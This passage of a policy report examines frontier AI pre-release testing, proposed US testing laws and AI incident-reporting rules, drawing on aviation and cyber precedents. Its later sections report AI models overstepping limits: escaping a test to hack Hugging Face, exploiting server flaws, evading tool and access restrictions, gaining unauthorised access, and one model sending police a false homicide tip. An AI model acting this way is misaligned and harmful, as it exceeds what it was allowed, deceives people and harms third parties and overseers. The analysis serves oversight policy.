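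It also binds the government very little. Officials can use their discretion to allow a release as well as to stop one, and a later administration could let the framework lapse without telling anyone. A statute would make both harder.

### What the voluntary phase could teach a legislature

Supporters can defend voluntary testing as a trial, just as they defend the companies' safety frameworks. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden expected that the order's framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. To write a good rule, legislators would want to know how well the tests predict real harm, how often they are wrong, how long they take, and whether companies change anything as a result.

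Little about this testing is public. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations but did not list the models or say how often a test led a company to change or delay a release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency. The new hacking benchmarks are classified. Officials from several agencies see the results, the developer sees those the government chooses to share, and most members of Congress will have to rely on summaries.

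Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, since a published set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But they could publish the threshold in general terms, the number of models tested and the time each test took without revealing any questions. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

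Like any voluntary pilot, the evaluations also cover only participants that chose to cooperate, and most of these companies have large safety teams. The evaluations have produced no results for developers that have never offered a model for testing, which are the developers for whom a legal requirement would matter most.

The dispute over Fable 5 is the most detailed public evidence on how well such testing works. Testers spent thousands of hours on the model before launch but either missed Amazon's technique or did not consider it serious, and it became a national security matter within three days of release. A rule that applied only before release would not have prevented the dispute, so a legislature would also need rules for flaws found afterwards.

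It would also need an agreed way to measure how serious a flaw is, which did not exist in June. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools would, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Governments might later use it to judge these companies' products, so it carries the same risk of standards capture as the European committee's work.

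### Proposals to make testing compulsory

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal laws in June, eight days apart. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is whether a failed test can stop a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most advanced models but could not block them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving the government the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The institute compares this with how aviation regulators test aircraft.

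OpenAI's version would limit the damage from a mistaken test, which matters while the tests are immature. It would also let a company release a model despite an alarming result, though the result would make it harder for the company to claim ignorance later. The June directive gave both companies reason to care about how a power to block works. Anthropic objected to the directive but still supported such a power, so long as a statute makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

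Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training as well as release. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks has a point that such a rule would cost a large developer proportionately less than a small one, and that Anthropic would help to shape it. That is a reason to look closely at the thresholds, but competitors' preference for a laxer rule doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

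By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

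By 4 December Congress had three detailed proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compared: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. The table lists them alongside the two companies' June proposals.

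| Proposal | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | No |
| Anthropic, June | Qualified independent evaluators | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, since every covered release would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if it found a model unacceptably dangerous |

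The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Conner would accept a power to restrict a model temporarily if the government had to disclose its use and courts could review it. A licensing statute could therefore protect developers better than the voluntary framework does.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for some harms their models cause to others. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. The present arrangement would probably continue until then, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

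Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that would require independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Trump cancelled one signing because he thought even a voluntary order might slow American companies, but his administration has since intervened in model releases more than that order required.

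Britain promised a law earlier and has made less progress. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers had not published the bill by the end of 2025, and the prime minister who made the promise left office in July 2026.

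A British law would have less force than an American one because the leading developers are American. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company might respond by releasing the model there later. The June directive also showed how much the UK institute depends on the US government. It covered every foreign national, which on its face included British government testers. If the unpublished framework restricts sharing models with other governments, a British law could require companies to hand over models that American rules forbid them to share.

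## Reporting of AI incidents

Testing before release misses some faults, so governments also want to know what goes wrong with AI models afterwards. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report serious incidents. Their rules mostly leave out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but companies can easily hide them, and a legal duty to report them might make people more guarded. American aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years by keeping one of its reporting systems voluntary.

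### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the work in 1976. NASA describes itself as an independent third party that receives the reports, removes identifying details and analyses them.

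Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it and add the anonymous account to a public database. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will waive the fine or suspension as long as the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days, did not commit it deliberately, and had a clean record for the previous five years.

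Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of certain serious incidents such as a fire in flight. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the sender's name attached, so people can't use the voluntary system to avoid the compulsory one.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The United States has roughly 1,200 civil aviation accidents a year, or about one for every 100 voluntary reports. These reports are good for finding hazards but can't show how common they are, because people choose what to report and a pilot who fears a suspension has an extra reason to report.

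The FAA has not made the reports compulsory, even though take-up is high and the agency controls the licences that pilots need. This is probably because compulsion would gain it little, since a pilot who reports only under orders can leave out important details. A welfare department trying to catch fraud has more to gain from compulsory enrolment, because the people who refuse to enrol are the ones it most wants to check.

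### Cyber incident reporting

American cybersecurity relied on voluntary reporting for much longer than Congress now thinks it should have. A 2015 law encouraged companies to share threat information with each other and the government by protecting them from lawsuits for doing so. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, hackers hid malicious code in widely used software, and in 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major source of fuel for the East Coast. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links these attacks to the change from voluntary to compulsory reporting.

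President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements won't take effect until CISA issues a final rule defining who must report and what.

CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations. Companies objected that it covered too many firms and would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and held more meetings with industry in June 2026. In July, it expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects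 to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

The CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). More than four and a half years after the Act passed, reporting incidents to CISA is still voluntary for everyone except federal civilian agencies. Associations of infrastructure operators, some of whose members would have to report under CIRCIA, have asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the 2015 law on voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

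CIRCIA borrows from aviation the rule that regulators generally may not punish a company on the basis of its own report. If the company does not report, CISA can subpoena the information, and the protection does not cover what the company then hands over.

### The 2023 reporting order and its revocation

The first federal reporting duty for AI developers applied whether or not anything had gone wrong. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require reports from companies training very large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a figure California later adopted, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report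 those clusters too.

The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. Biden had imposed the duty under existing powers, without a vote in Congress, so his successor could end it the same way. It had also lasted less than fifteen months, too short for other agencies or companies to depend on the reports.

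### The Hiroshima Process reports

On the day Biden signed his order, the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which came out of talks called the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. The OECD publishes organisations' answers to a long questionnaire about topics such as how they assess risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, but it does not ask them to list incidents.

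The OECD published the first 20 reports that April. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, from several large Japanese companies, including Fujitsu and NTT, and from some much smaller organisations. The OECD's analysis found that the large technology companies generally used more advanced methods to evaluate risks.

The reports are hard to compare in more detail because respondents answer mostly in their own words and decide how much to disclose, and nobody audits the answers. One company may describe its incident procedure at length while another with a better procedure describes it in one sentence. The framework also provides no information about developers that do not respond.

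### Incident rules in AI laws

The newer duties concern incidents themselves. California justifies its duty by pointing to the failings of voluntary reporting. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, says on the web page where developers file reports (*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*) that not all developers had given the public consistent and sufficient information.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
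|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act, New York | Broadly the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state, which is setting up an AI office in its financial regulator |
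| EU Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The fines for failing to report are the same as for other breaches of these laws, so they are far larger in the EU than in the states.

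California also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Under the EU Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Companies that have not signed the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay.

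California's incident-reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, keeps the reports out of public records. The state will publish only anonymous totals in annual reports, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. California may also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, which can be just a guidance document. A developer that chooses this route breaks state law if it then fails to follow the guidance, so federal advice could become binding in California.

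These laws would miss many of the incidents that have alarmed people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

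### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by its models on other organisations' websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

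On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

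The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The tip would not have counted as an incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the model had not tried to evade its developer's controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Even if a law had covered the tip, the news might not have come much sooner, because all three sets of deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. They would have shortened only the time between Anthropic finding the tip and telling the police.

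Finding an incident can take much longer than reporting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. It missed the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A pilot usually knows about a near miss at once, but an AI developer may have nothing to report unless it searches for incidents.

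Anthropic's October disclosure quickly led to a mandate. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported it the same day. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of press coverage, all AI companies must now report security incidents and fix their causes, but the administration has not specified penalties. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, so it is unclear what the administration could do to a company that refused, except use powers meant for other purposes, as it did in June.

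### What a duty gains and loses

Compulsory reporting mainly improves coverage. Anthropic chose to publish its findings, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, but a developer that has published nothing may have had no incidents, failed to detect them or kept them quiet. Penalties for not reporting make hiding incidents riskier. Compulsory reporting can also make reports easier to compare by giving every company the same definition, form and deadline.

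Incident counts would still mislead unless companies also reported how thoroughly they had searched. Suppose one company searches 481 million transcripts and reports four incidents, while another searches 10,000 and reports none. The second looks safer, but its search was too small to reliably find incidents that rare. Requiring companies to state how many transcripts they searched, and how, would remove much of the disadvantage of searching thoroughly.

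The usual concern is that mandatory reporting makes companies less candid. They may report only what the definition strictly covers, after lawyers have removed anything that sounds like an admission. Near misses are the most likely to go unreported, since nobody outside the company may know they happened. Broadening the definition to include them could bring an agency more minor reports than it can read, as companies warned CISA.

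Evidence from Denmark suggests that fear of punishment discourages open reporting more than compulsion does. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, including air traffic controllers, but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment for what they reported. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 a year before. Because the law changed several things at once, the duty to report may have contributed little to the increase, but it plainly did not stop controllers from reporting.

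Compulsory and voluntary reporting can also run side by side. American aviation has combined them since 1976, and European aviation law has required both since 2015. They work together because compulsory reporting covers a short list of events that are hard to hide, while voluntary reporting covers everything else and can't be used to avoid a compulsory report.

AI has only part of this arrangement. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and lets members of the public report too, but it offers companies no immunity. Cal OES can pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, so a company that voluntarily reports a near miss can't be sure who will read the report. CAISI, the federal centre that tests models, has no power to punish anyone and could perhaps take NASA's role. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed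 the export controls on Anthropic, and developers may not trust it to keep reports confidential.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Removing a pilot's name and flight number hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an account of one model's behaviour might identify its developer to anyone who follows the field. Managers could also often guess which employee had written a report. A confidential system for AI would probably have to publish less detail than NASA does and rely more on sending warnings directly to the other developers.
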